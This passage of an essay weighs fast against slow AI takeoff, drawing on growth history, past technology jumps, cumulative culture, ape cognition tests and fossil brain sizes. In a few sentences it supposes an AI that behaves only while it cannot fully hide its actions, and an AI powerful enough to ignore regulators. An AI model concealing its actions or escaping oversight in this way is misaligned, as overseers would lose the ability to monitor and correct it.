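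If AI output grows fivefold a year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces a third as much as humans. Total output has risen by only about a third, plus ordinary growth, over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a perfect exponential in both cases, so the test depends on how fast AI grows as well as on whether it jumps, and a smooth trend can fail it.

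In the same comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

### Two readings of economic history

Hanson bases his gradualism on the history of growth, which he divides into long periods of steady growth separated by rare shifts to a much faster rate. His approximate figures are below.

| Source of growth | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
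|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunter-gatherers | 250,000 years | about 140 times |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 70 times |

If AI brought another shift of the same size as the last two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson still counts as a gradualist because he expects the gains to be spread across many firms and inventions. In the earlier shifts, no single farmer or factory owner took over the world. The table's first row fits poorly with the others because it tracks brain size, while they track human population and output.

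Hanson's pattern could easily fail Christiano's test. Suppose the old economy doubles every 15 years, and a new sector starts at 0.1 percent of its size and doubles every month. After ten months the new sector is as big as the old economy. World output has then doubled in under a year, after growing by only a fifth in the four years before the sector appeared.

Christiano reads the same history as a single accelerating curve. His *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, and later ones took about 600, 200, 100 and 40. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, an eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four, two and one years, and takeoff is automatically slow by his definition. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the curve is continuous because it follows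 one trend, but that the Industrial Revolution still "exploded out of nowhere" on a scale of millennia.

For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found them only before 3000 BC, during the spread of farming, for which output estimates are little more than guesses. The closest later case was the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, which followed 1,200 years with no overall doubling. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

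So these data give neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky a strong case, though Christiano can point to five thousand years without a violation of his test, and Yudkowsky can point to farming and to humans themselves. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* doubts that the record gives much reason to expect another explosion, and finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a separate transition rather than part of one long curve. Christiano's own list also shows the acceleration stopping. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still.

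### Jumps in past technologies

If progress is usually smooth when people are trying to achieve it, the history of technology should contain few large jumps. AI Impacts examined 38 trends that its researchers thought might contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a hundred years ahead. Because they selected for jumps, the result is not a fair estimate of how often jumps happen. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to survey technologies without that bias and got a rate of 24 percent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the rate for AI might be as low as 5 percent. His reasons were that the field is sixty years old, that nothing in it resembles the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and that a jump near the human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

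Many of the jumps were in a single feature of a technology rather than in its overall value. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, about six times the previous record for anything people had launched. The gun achieved little militarily. This fits Christiano's argument well, since armies were competing to win the war, not to fire shells as high as possible.

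The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits it less well. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but ships made the fastest crossings until an aeroplane could fly the whole distance. The first one to do so was far faster than any ship, so the record time fell suddenly, even though people had cared about it for centuries.

AI Impacts had seen no argument that justified putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", although it regards the question as open. Sempere's estimate suggests that "extremely low" is too strong, but the evidence supports the weaker claim that large jumps in a technology's overall value are uncommon.

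### Whether developers will find what evolution missed

Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he thinks is 50 percent likely. The second is that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs, which he thinks is only 30 percent likely. If the two are independent, there is a 15 percent chance that both are true. Ngo warns that his numbers are very rough, and says that writing the essay moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

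Ngo questions the argument from evolution because culture may be of little use to a species until its other mental abilities are close to human. If so, evolution didn't neglect an easy improvement. The benefit appeared suddenly, and it might do so for AI as well. The direct test would be to breed chimpanzees for cultural skills over a few thousand years. Ngo finds it fairly plausible that the breeding would succeed, as Christiano's argument requires.

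Ngo's doubt about developers draws on the history of AI. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Ngo also suspects that scientists who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could bring chimpanzees huge gains.

An overlooked idea may weaken Christiano's case more in AI than in other fields, because computing power keeps growing until someone finds the idea. If a new training method adds 10 units of ability regardless of computing power, finding it late doesn't change the size of the gain. But if the method triples what the available computers can already do, it adds 2 units to a system at 1 and 200 units to a system at 100. Ngo thinks AI used to resemble the first case and may now resemble the second. He would therefore compare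 AI with fields in which an essential resource was rapidly getting cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general.

He also questions whether developers select for usefulness. They choose the tasks and feedback, but an automatic training process sets a neural network's internal details. If the abilities they want are hard to measure, they may train on easier tasks and hope the skills carry over, as happened with the language model GPT-3. A big gain could then arrive as a side effect, much as it did in human evolution.

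This last objection seems to me the more serious one, because it denies the premise that separates AI from evolution. But Christiano's argument still works if developers are slow to find some simple changes, provided those changes rarely cause a large jump in usefulness when somebody finds them. Ngo himself gives a reason why such jumps might be rare. People can make up for an AI's missing skills, so an incomplete system is still worth paying for, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. The best evidence would be a record of how much each new training method improved results when it was discovered, and whether the improvement was larger on bigger computers.

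### Yudkowsky's reply: smooth in hindsight

Yudkowsky denies that a change in what selection favours can explain away the human leap. Like Soares, he stresses that brains evolved for simpler tasks, such as chipping flint, could also build nuclear plants. He argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if this many abilities arrived together, small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind must be able to bring them all at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI researchers could come across such a change too.

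Christiano can accept that such changes exist and still expect developers to find them early, while their systems are otherwise weak. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true", but he does not accept that years must then pass before the systems become dangerous. Somebody could quickly run the same design with a hundred times more computing power. Evidence on the length of this delay would come from how quickly AI systems go from barely managing a kind of work to doing it better than people.

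He also denies that having most of a technology produces most of its effect. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to behave, but it might stop behaving once it was sure it could hide everything. Christiano replies that a system able to transform itself in a day would come after one that could do it in a month, and the slower system would have transformed itself first.

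Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky thinks a modest amount of new technology produced a sharp jump in ability. Christiano thinks the jump equalled only a few years of progress, and that it happened because a large laboratory entered a field of individual programmers and small teams. He expects such jumps to become rarer as spending on AI reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replies that heavy spending on AI in general doesn't mean heavy spending on the approach that matters, just as the Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all transport research. To judge between them, it would help to know whether major advances come from the best-funded approaches or from neglected ones, and how far ahead those advances put their inventors.

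His most general reply is that a smooth trend may be visible only to someone who already knows what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports a better test score when it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed when it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate never changed, but nobody knew beforehand which year would matter. Real language models improved fairly steadily at predicting the next word in a standard collection of text, but that trend didn't show when they would be able to write a working program.

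On this view, smoothness in one measure does not make the important abilities predictable. One could check this by collecting forecasts made in advance from trend lines and seeing whether they gave the right dates for particular abilities. Christiano offered to make such forecasts for revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky mostly declined to use economic measures. He expects regulation to keep AI from speeding up growth much, so that output stays near its usual trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators ends the world.

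That makes his view hard, but not impossible, to test in time. A post in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a thread of Christiano's notes, argues that anyone who expects a fast takeoff also predicts that weaker AI will have limited economic effects first, perhaps under 10 trillion dollars. Effects from weaker AI approaching that size would count against a fast takeoff.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had thought this twice as likely as Christiano did, so by the rule Christiano applied to the human leap, it should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, at least on how fast AI would learn mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence about whether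 the world economy will double in four years before it doubles in one.

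## The case for culture: accumulated knowledge made the difference

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how evolution changed the human brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead attributes most of humans' advantage over other animals to *cumulative culture*, a stock of shared knowledge too large for any one person to have invented. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) argues that a person without this knowledge would not be much more intelligent than an ape.

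Henrich thinks culture also changed our genes. Once a group knew how to cook, hunt and make tools, quick learners left more descendants. Selection then favoured larger brains, which could hold more know-how, and that made learning even more valuable. So Henrich accepts that human brains improved, but he thinks culture drove much of the improvement.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothes. The explorers had good brains, but they couldn't work this out in time. The essay concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none".

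That goes too far. The explorers show that human intelligence achieves little without knowledge, but not that a chimpanzee could do much with the same knowledge. People have raised apes in their homes, and none learned a skilled human profession such as engineering. The ability to absorb a culture may itself be a large mental difference between humans and apes.

### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

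*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) investigated where that difference lies by testing 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school. They should have been ahead on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from one another.

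Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. Six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
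| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The overall social score is the average of the three social rows, so copying alone accounts for about two thirds of the gap in that score between children and chimpanzees. This fits Henrich's theory well, because culture depends on copying, but each participant had only three copying trials.

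Chimpanzees and children tied on physical tasks overall, but their scores on some individual tasks differed greatly. Chimpanzees used the stick successfully 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. Children did better at the other three tasks about causes, such as choosing the cup that rattled when the experimenter shook it (85 percent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Such a skill would help with engineering as well as culture, so it would be closer to general intelligence than to a special talent for learning from others.

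Age is a more basic problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers had matched much older animals. Because the children had to be too young for school, the experiment can't show what a human adult without culture could do. Older children do far better than apes on physical problems, but either schooling or further brain development could be responsible.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists other differences between the groups in experiments of this kind. The apes sat behind bars or mesh and had grown up in institutions, while the children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things and hand them over. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the apes as a group did worse than children, but the two raised by people did about as well as the children. Two animals is a very small sample, but the result suggests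 that upbringing accounts for some of the gap.

Two of the 2007 experimenters, Tomasello and Call (2008), had already answered similar criticisms. They argued that control experiments had ruled out most of these problems, and that captive apes seem, if anything, more able than wild ones, especially when people have raised them. But this last point also supports the critics' case, since it means contact with people can raise an ape's scores.

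Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, note that many captive apes lost their mothers when young, and that nobody knows how long the damage to their social learning lasts. They warn against treating traumatised animals' scores as the upper limit for their species.

The tests may also be too coarse to detect real differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. Chimpanzees beat macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. Ravens also do well, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Perhaps monkeys and ravens are about as clever as chimpanzees at everyday problems. But if the tests are too coarse, the tie between toddlers and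 chimpanzees on physical tasks tells us little, though coarseness is a much weaker explanation for the gap in copying.

### How slightly better copying can produce far more knowledge

A simple calculation shows why copying might matter so much. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the knowledge it inherits and adds one new unit. If the stock is *K*, the next generation has *fK* + 1. The stock stops growing when the loss, (1 − *f*)*K*, equals the one unit added, so it settles at

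*K* = 1/(1 − *f*)

| Fraction kept (*f*) | Final stock | Generations to reach half of it, starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |

This illustration, which is not fitted to any data, shows how smooth improvement can cross a threshold. Suppose metalworking requires 50 units of knowledge. Raising *f* from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a quarter of a unit, and even at 0.97 the stock levels off at 33. At 0.98 it approaches 50, and at 0.99 it goes well past 50. If *f* rose by a hundredth at a time, metalworking would seem to appear suddenly, even without any unusual change in people's brains.

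The stock of knowledge would also take a long time to build up. At 0.99, it would take 69 generations to reach half its final size, or about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. A population could therefore have all the mental abilities needed for a rich culture long before it left any sign of one.

Knowledge also helps people make discoveries. Suppose each existing unit leads to *g* new units per generation, on top of the one unit that arrives anyway. The next generation has (*f* + *g*)*K* + 1 units. If *g* is 0.05 and *f* is 0.94, the stock levels off at 100. If *f* is 0.96, it grows by at least 1 percent every generation and never levels off. The dividing line is *f* + *g* = 1, like *k* = 1 in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

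Lewis and Laland (2012) studied a more realistic model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* and also found that accurate copying mattered most. Modifying or combining existing traits had less influence, and inventing new ones from scratch seemed unimportant. The simple formula conflicts with this last finding, because in that formula doubling the number of inventions per generation doubles the final stock. The version in which existing knowledge generates more knowledge is closer to their result, since most of its new ideas come from old ones.

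Laboratory experiments also support the case for culture. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers make things such as paper aeroplanes or baskets, each learning from the people before. Their products are more likely to keep improving when the volunteers can talk or teach, and when groups are larger. Designs can improve without anyone understanding why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones. This supports Henrich's claim that a culture can contain more knowledge than its members have. But the volunteers were all human, so the experiments don't show what made our ancestors such good copiers.

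### Why other species have so little cumulative culture

Many animals learn from others. Kalan and Tennie cite evidence of this in all the great apes, and in birds, whales, reptiles and insects. Some animals also accumulate improvements. Pigeons that fly with experienced partners find better routes over successive "generations" of birds, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this in simulated navigators without sophisticated thought or communication. But a route can't get shorter than a straight line, and nothing in the process leads the pigeons to a new kind of problem.

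Ngo put 45 percent on the main explanation being Christiano's, which Ngo treats as an oversight by evolution. He put 40 percent on culture being of little use without other skills, and 15 percent on cultural skills being too complicated to evolve without those other skills. He doubts the oversight explanation partly because chimpanzees help one another. Helping is hard to evolve for the same reason as teaching, because the benefits go to others, but it can start among relatives. If teaching would have been even more useful, it is odd that it didn't start the same way.

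Shah objected to the word "oversight". He asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little culture would have more offspring. If it wouldn't, there was no oversight, because natural selection favors only traits that lead to more offspring.

Henrich suggests why the answer might be no. A big brain needs a lot of energy, so evolution favors it only when there is a lot to learn. But useful know-how can't build up until brains are big enough to hold it. He speculates that our ancestors got around this problem by living on the ground, where their hands were free for tools and predators forced them into larger groups with more people to copy. Lasting bonds between parents then gave slow-growing children more relatives to feed and teach them.

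*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* finds a similar trap in a computer simulation. When most of the simulated animals started out learning from one another, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once the accuracy of copying passed 85 percent. When most started out learning alone, which is more plausible, copying had to be almost perfect. The simulation was designed to be hard on social learners, so it may overstate the accuracy required. But it shows a way that many species could have a little culture and never develop much more.

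*Limits to Learning* offers a simpler answer, that some species had to be first and humans then developed too quickly for any other to catch up. That could explain why there is only one such species now, but not why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years that animals had brains before humans existed.

The trap gives little reason to expect a jump in AI, because a company, unlike natural selection, can accept a loss now for a gain later. A threshold in ability, such as *f* + *g* = 1, gives more reason to expect one, because engineers would cross it too. They might anticipate the threshold, but only if they knew which quantity to measure.

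### Pope's bottleneck and Kulveit's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a specific cause that AI developers have already avoided. He is answering Soares, who uses "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden spread of an AI's abilities into new fields.

Pope notes that almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. It passes on its genes, but these change very slowly. A brain that updates itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one in the same time. Pope calculates that if culture saved just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Brains could therefore have improved quite smoothly for millions of years with little visible effect, until people began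 to pass on enough of what they learned.

The figure of 100,000 is very rough. It rests on a guess about the saved fraction and on the assumption that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. But the argument requires only a very large ratio, which is plausible because culture changes much faster than genes do.

Pope argues that AI training has no such reserve. Developers put most of their computing power into a single long run, rather than training a model for a billion steps, throwing it away, making one small change to the design and starting again. They usually train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little computation. If every model takes ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would barely speed up training.

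Pope concludes that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his reasoning would rule out almost any historical comparison, since the mechanism behind one event rarely applies exactly to another. The objection seems fair. If Pope is right about what caused the human leap, that leap is poor evidence for a jump in AI, but it may still illustrate how unused capacity can build up unnoticed.

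In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the history behind this argument. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that a lot of information could already pass from parent to child. He finds it suspicious that animals went so long without building on this ability if passing on more information was so valuable.

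He suggests that ancestral humans may have had plenty of capacity for culture but nothing worth passing on. In his toy example, anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a 50 percent advantage in fitness. A species might be able to copy the string long before anyone stumbled on it, and the change would be abrupt once someone did. On this view, culture began a second evolutionary search that found fire, language and trade, with ideas competing and spreading much faster than genes.

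Kulveit also warns against inferring the original cause from people alive today. Human children are much better at absorbing knowledge than young chimpanzees, but thousands of generations of life with culture may have made them so. Similarly, chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks domestication began with an unusually harmless wolf. The gap between the 86 and 10 percent copying scores in the Herrmann experiment may also reflect how culture changed humans more than how culture began.

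A commenter replied that only language can carry general knowledge about the world, which imitation and beaver dams can't, and that culture takes off when each generation passes on enough knowledge to make up for what is lost at death. This is close to the threshold in the formula above. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of invention that can arrive suddenly. Pope's bottleneck can still describe why culture was powerful, but Kulveit's reply makes the start of culture look more like a jump. How smoothly our ancestors' capacity for culture rose depends partly on working memory and how much information a mind can handle, which a later section covers.

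### Whether the gain can happen again

If culture made the difference and the gain comes only once, as Cannell claims, AI may already have most of the benefit. *Limits to Learning* compares training on human text to a child's imitation of adults, and Pope says developers have already applied the human left turn to their systems. An AI that joined human culture as a slightly better learner would speed up that culture without starting a new one.

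According to *Limits to Learning*, the remaining work is to find out things that nobody has written down, which is slow. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, took only days to surpass what people had learned over centuries of play, but it could practise without limit by playing itself, which isn't possible for most of real life. If the paper is right, AI should advance fastest where a computer can set problems and check the answers, as in Go and much of mathematics, and more slowly where it has to wait for the results of experiments.

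Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI could take over more of AI research, and progress would speed up sharply once it contributed more than humans. Or AI systems could gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. In both cases, as in culture, each round of learning feeds the next. But Pope expects a smaller jump than the human one, because neither route would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than what came before.

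Kulveit is less sure that the reserve is gone. His example was GPT-4, which could learn something new during a chat but would know nothing about it in the next one. This is the bottleneck that Pope says machine learning lacks. Pope's argument holds up well for training, but a model that millions of people use every day encounters many problems after its training ends. A method that saved even a small part of what the model learned from those problems and gave it to every copy could bring a second gain like the one culture gave humans.

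AI systems might also find a better way to teach one another. Developers can transfer skills from one model to another by having the first write a huge number of examples in human language and training the second on them. A commenter on Kulveit's post mentions a report by Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s. The report's premise is that human language is an inefficient format for this. A format better suited to neural networks might carry much more information. When a developer copies a whole model, *f* in the formula is already 1, because the copy keeps everything the original learned. Combining what many different models have learned is harder, but it would raise *g*, the rate at which old knowledge produces new.

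Either possibility could develop gradually. Developers could save a few lessons at first and more each year, and the benefits might rise steadily too. But the calculation with *f* and *g* shows that steady improvement in sharing can have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones. The useful measurements would be how much of what a deployed system learns reaches its successors, and how much each successor adds.

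## What fossils and stone tools show about the pace of change

Most of the direct evidence for how fast our ancestors changed comes from skulls and stone tools. Skulls show how big the brain was, and tools show a little of what their makers could do. Brain size and toolmaking did not advance together. Hominins (humans and the extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees) were flaking stone more than a million years before their brains began to grow much, and they changed the world most after their brains had stopped growing.

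### Brain volumes

The volume inside a skull closely approximates the volume of the brain. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The ages are conventional round figures.

| Group | Years before present | Mean volume | Skulls | Multiple of chimpanzee mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 ml | – | 1.0 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 | 1.1 |
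| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3–2 million | 461 ml | 9 | 1.1 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 | 1.5 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.9–1.5 million | 825 ml | 4 | 2.0 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.6–0.1 million | 959 ml | 15 | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 300,000–12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 | 3.7 |
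| *Homo sapiens*, today | living | 1,330 ml | over 500 | 3.3 |

A living person's brain is about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, not four times, and about three times the size of *Australopithecus afarensis*'s. The increase is fourfold only if measured from the oldest hominins, each known from a single skull of 300 to 370 ml. The smaller ratio slightly helps Yudkowsky's argument that a large gain in ability did not need vastly more hardware.

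The last two rows count against treating brain size as a measure of power. Brains today are about 11 percent smaller than those of Ice Age people, yet farming, cities and spaceflight all came after brain size peaked. Another counterexample is *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain was about 426 ml, but according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), the species could make sophisticated tools.

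### Steps or a slope

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls and grouped the skulls into 100,000-year bins. He then compared the difference in size between two skulls with the time between them. If growth is steady, doubling the time doubles the difference. If change is random, the difference grows only with the square root of time, and if size stays about the same, the difference doesn't grow at all.

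He found four phases. Brains stayed roughly the same size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, stayed level again until 700,000, and then grew until near the end of the Ice Age. The dates dividing these phases are uncertain, and the second pause could have ended at almost any time between 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago.

The skulls show changes in the speed of growth but no single leap. Gingerich's trend line rises about 3.8-fold over the whole period. Even if all of that growth fell within the two growth phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, brains would have grown by only about 1 percent every 9,000 years.

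Species averages could still conceal a different kind of jump. According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge applied to hominins in the 1970s, a species changes little during its existence, and most change happens quickly when a new species splits off. Suppose one species has an average brain volume of 600 ml and its successor 900 ml. If brain volume stayed constant within each species, all the growth came with the new species. But if it rose from 500 to 700 ml in the first and from 700 to 1,100 ml in the second, the averages would be the same even though all the growth happened within species.

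In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these possibilities using 285 skulls. They described the age of each skull with two numbers, the average age of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. They then tested which number predicted brain size after accounting for body weight and how closely the species were related. Since experts disagree about dates, weights and family trees, they ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees.

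Time within a species predicted larger brains, but time between species and the number of times a lineage had split did not. Brain size also increased faster in later species, with much steeper slopes in *Homo heidelbergensis*, *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals than the shallow one in *Australopithecus africanus*. This is good evidence against bursts of growth when new species appeared. The weakest part of the evidence is body weight, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate and the researchers had to draw one at random from a plausible range.

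Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Du and colleagues that attributed 64 to 88 percent of the growth in brain size to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that brain size relative to body size grew at an accelerating rate.

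Tattersall and colleagues still describe the growth as "extremely episodic and irregular", and Gingerich's pauses seem to support them. But Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that a weak, persistent pressure mixed with a lot of random variation will look like a trend over long periods and irregular over short ones. Gingerich also put all the skulls in one line and ignored body weight, so his pauses and Püschel's slopes don't measure quite the same thing.

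Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, measured the shape and size of 57 fossil braincases and 24 recent ones and compared six models of how they evolved. For the main change in our own lineage, toward a higher and broader braincase, a random walk received 96 percent of the statistical support, and gradual selection in one direction received less than 4 percent. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew when a constraint on their size eased, perhaps because meat and cooking supplied more energy. If so, the extra energy could explain growth that Yudkowsky attributes to better wiring.

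I don't put much weight on those percentages. The sequence leading to *Homo sapiens* has only six points, and the method penalises the directional model for having an extra parameter. It also favoured "stasis" for overall braincase size, which clearly grew between early *Homo* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may not have enough data to test the more complicated models, and that they measured the outside of the skull. A random walk also consists of small steps, so their result is not evidence of a sudden leap.

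### How many steps a stone tool takes

We can infer little about behaviour from brain size. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, studied behaviour by counting the distinct steps, such as preparing an edge before striking it, in 62 ways of making stone tools from 57 sites. For comparison, they also counted the steps in other primates' tools, untrained people's work and random flaking, which took between one and six steps.

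| Period | Steps | Against the one-to-six baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | inside it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | overlaps it and slightly exceeds it |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | far exceeds it at the top |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, well before the oldest known *Homo sapiens*. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that this may have been before our ancestors split from those of the Neanderthals. Controlled fire, hearths and stone blades with handles also date from roughly this period.

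For more than two and a half million years, toolmakers used hardly more steps than an untrained person might work out alone. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's impression that tools improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. The late rise in steps is closer to what Henrich's theory predicts. It began at about the time of Gingerich's second phase of brain growth, as expected if culture and brains were driving each other, but the dates are too imprecise to show which changed first.

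The baseline is open to doubt. The untrained people in the experiments had modern brains, perhaps 40 percent larger than those of *Homo erectus*. If *Homo erectus* was less inventive than they were, it may have needed teachers to reach six steps, and cumulative culture would be older than it looks. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) points out that modern novices' tools don't match the ancient ones, so an equal number of steps need not mean equal skill. The longest known sequence from any period also tends to grow as archaeologists describe more sites, although this seems unlikely to explain a rise from 7 to 18.

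The timing of the big advance depends on what is measured. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that the length of cutting edge obtained from a given weight of stone rose sharply between the earliest tools and those of the Neanderthals' time, then levelled off. Stone blades kept getting smaller, and shrank fastest while the other two measures were levelling off, as people began to build weapons from several parts. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) counts levels of planning, with one action nested inside another, and finds four in the earliest flaking and six in the more advanced kind that followed, a modest gain compared with the jump in the number of steps.

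The early sites loosely support Christiano's expectation that hominins' numbers and range grew more smoothly than their technology. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates simple flaked tools to 2.9 million years ago in Kenya, 2.44 million in Algeria and 2.22 million in southern Africa, with sites becoming more common over the following million years. By about 1.8 million years ago, hominins with brains averaging only 640 ml were living in the Caucasus. Hominins had by then spread across much of Africa and into Asia with tools made in a handful of steps. The support is only loose because the dates depend on where archaeologists have dug and more than one species may have made the tools.

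### The revolution of 50,000 years ago

For much of the twentieth century, many archaeologists thought that modern behaviour began abruptly around 50,000 years ago, and in Europe it does look that way. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, earlier stone tools come in a narrow range of simple forms, and a practised modern knapper can copy one in minutes. Later carved bone points and beads, by contrast, vary so much that an archaeologist can tell whether a piece comes from Spain, France or Germany. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic mutation had reorganised the brain. If he were right, human evolution would be a clear example of a small biological change having enormous effects.

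Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this view in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that Europe's record looks abrupt because people who already behaved in modern ways arrived there from Africa. In Africa, the supposed signs of modernity, such as blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance exchange, appear at different sites and at very different dates, some more than 200,000 years ago.

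Later African finds have mostly supported them. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will* shows 76,000-year-old perforated shells, apparently beads, from Blombos Cave in South Africa. Key's chronology spreads other inventions over an even longer time, with systematic bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, definite use of fire by 780,000, and wooden structures and spears by 400,000. Between 320,000 and 280,000 years ago, toolmakers in Kenya and South Africa were preparing stones so that one blow would remove a flake of the shape they wanted.

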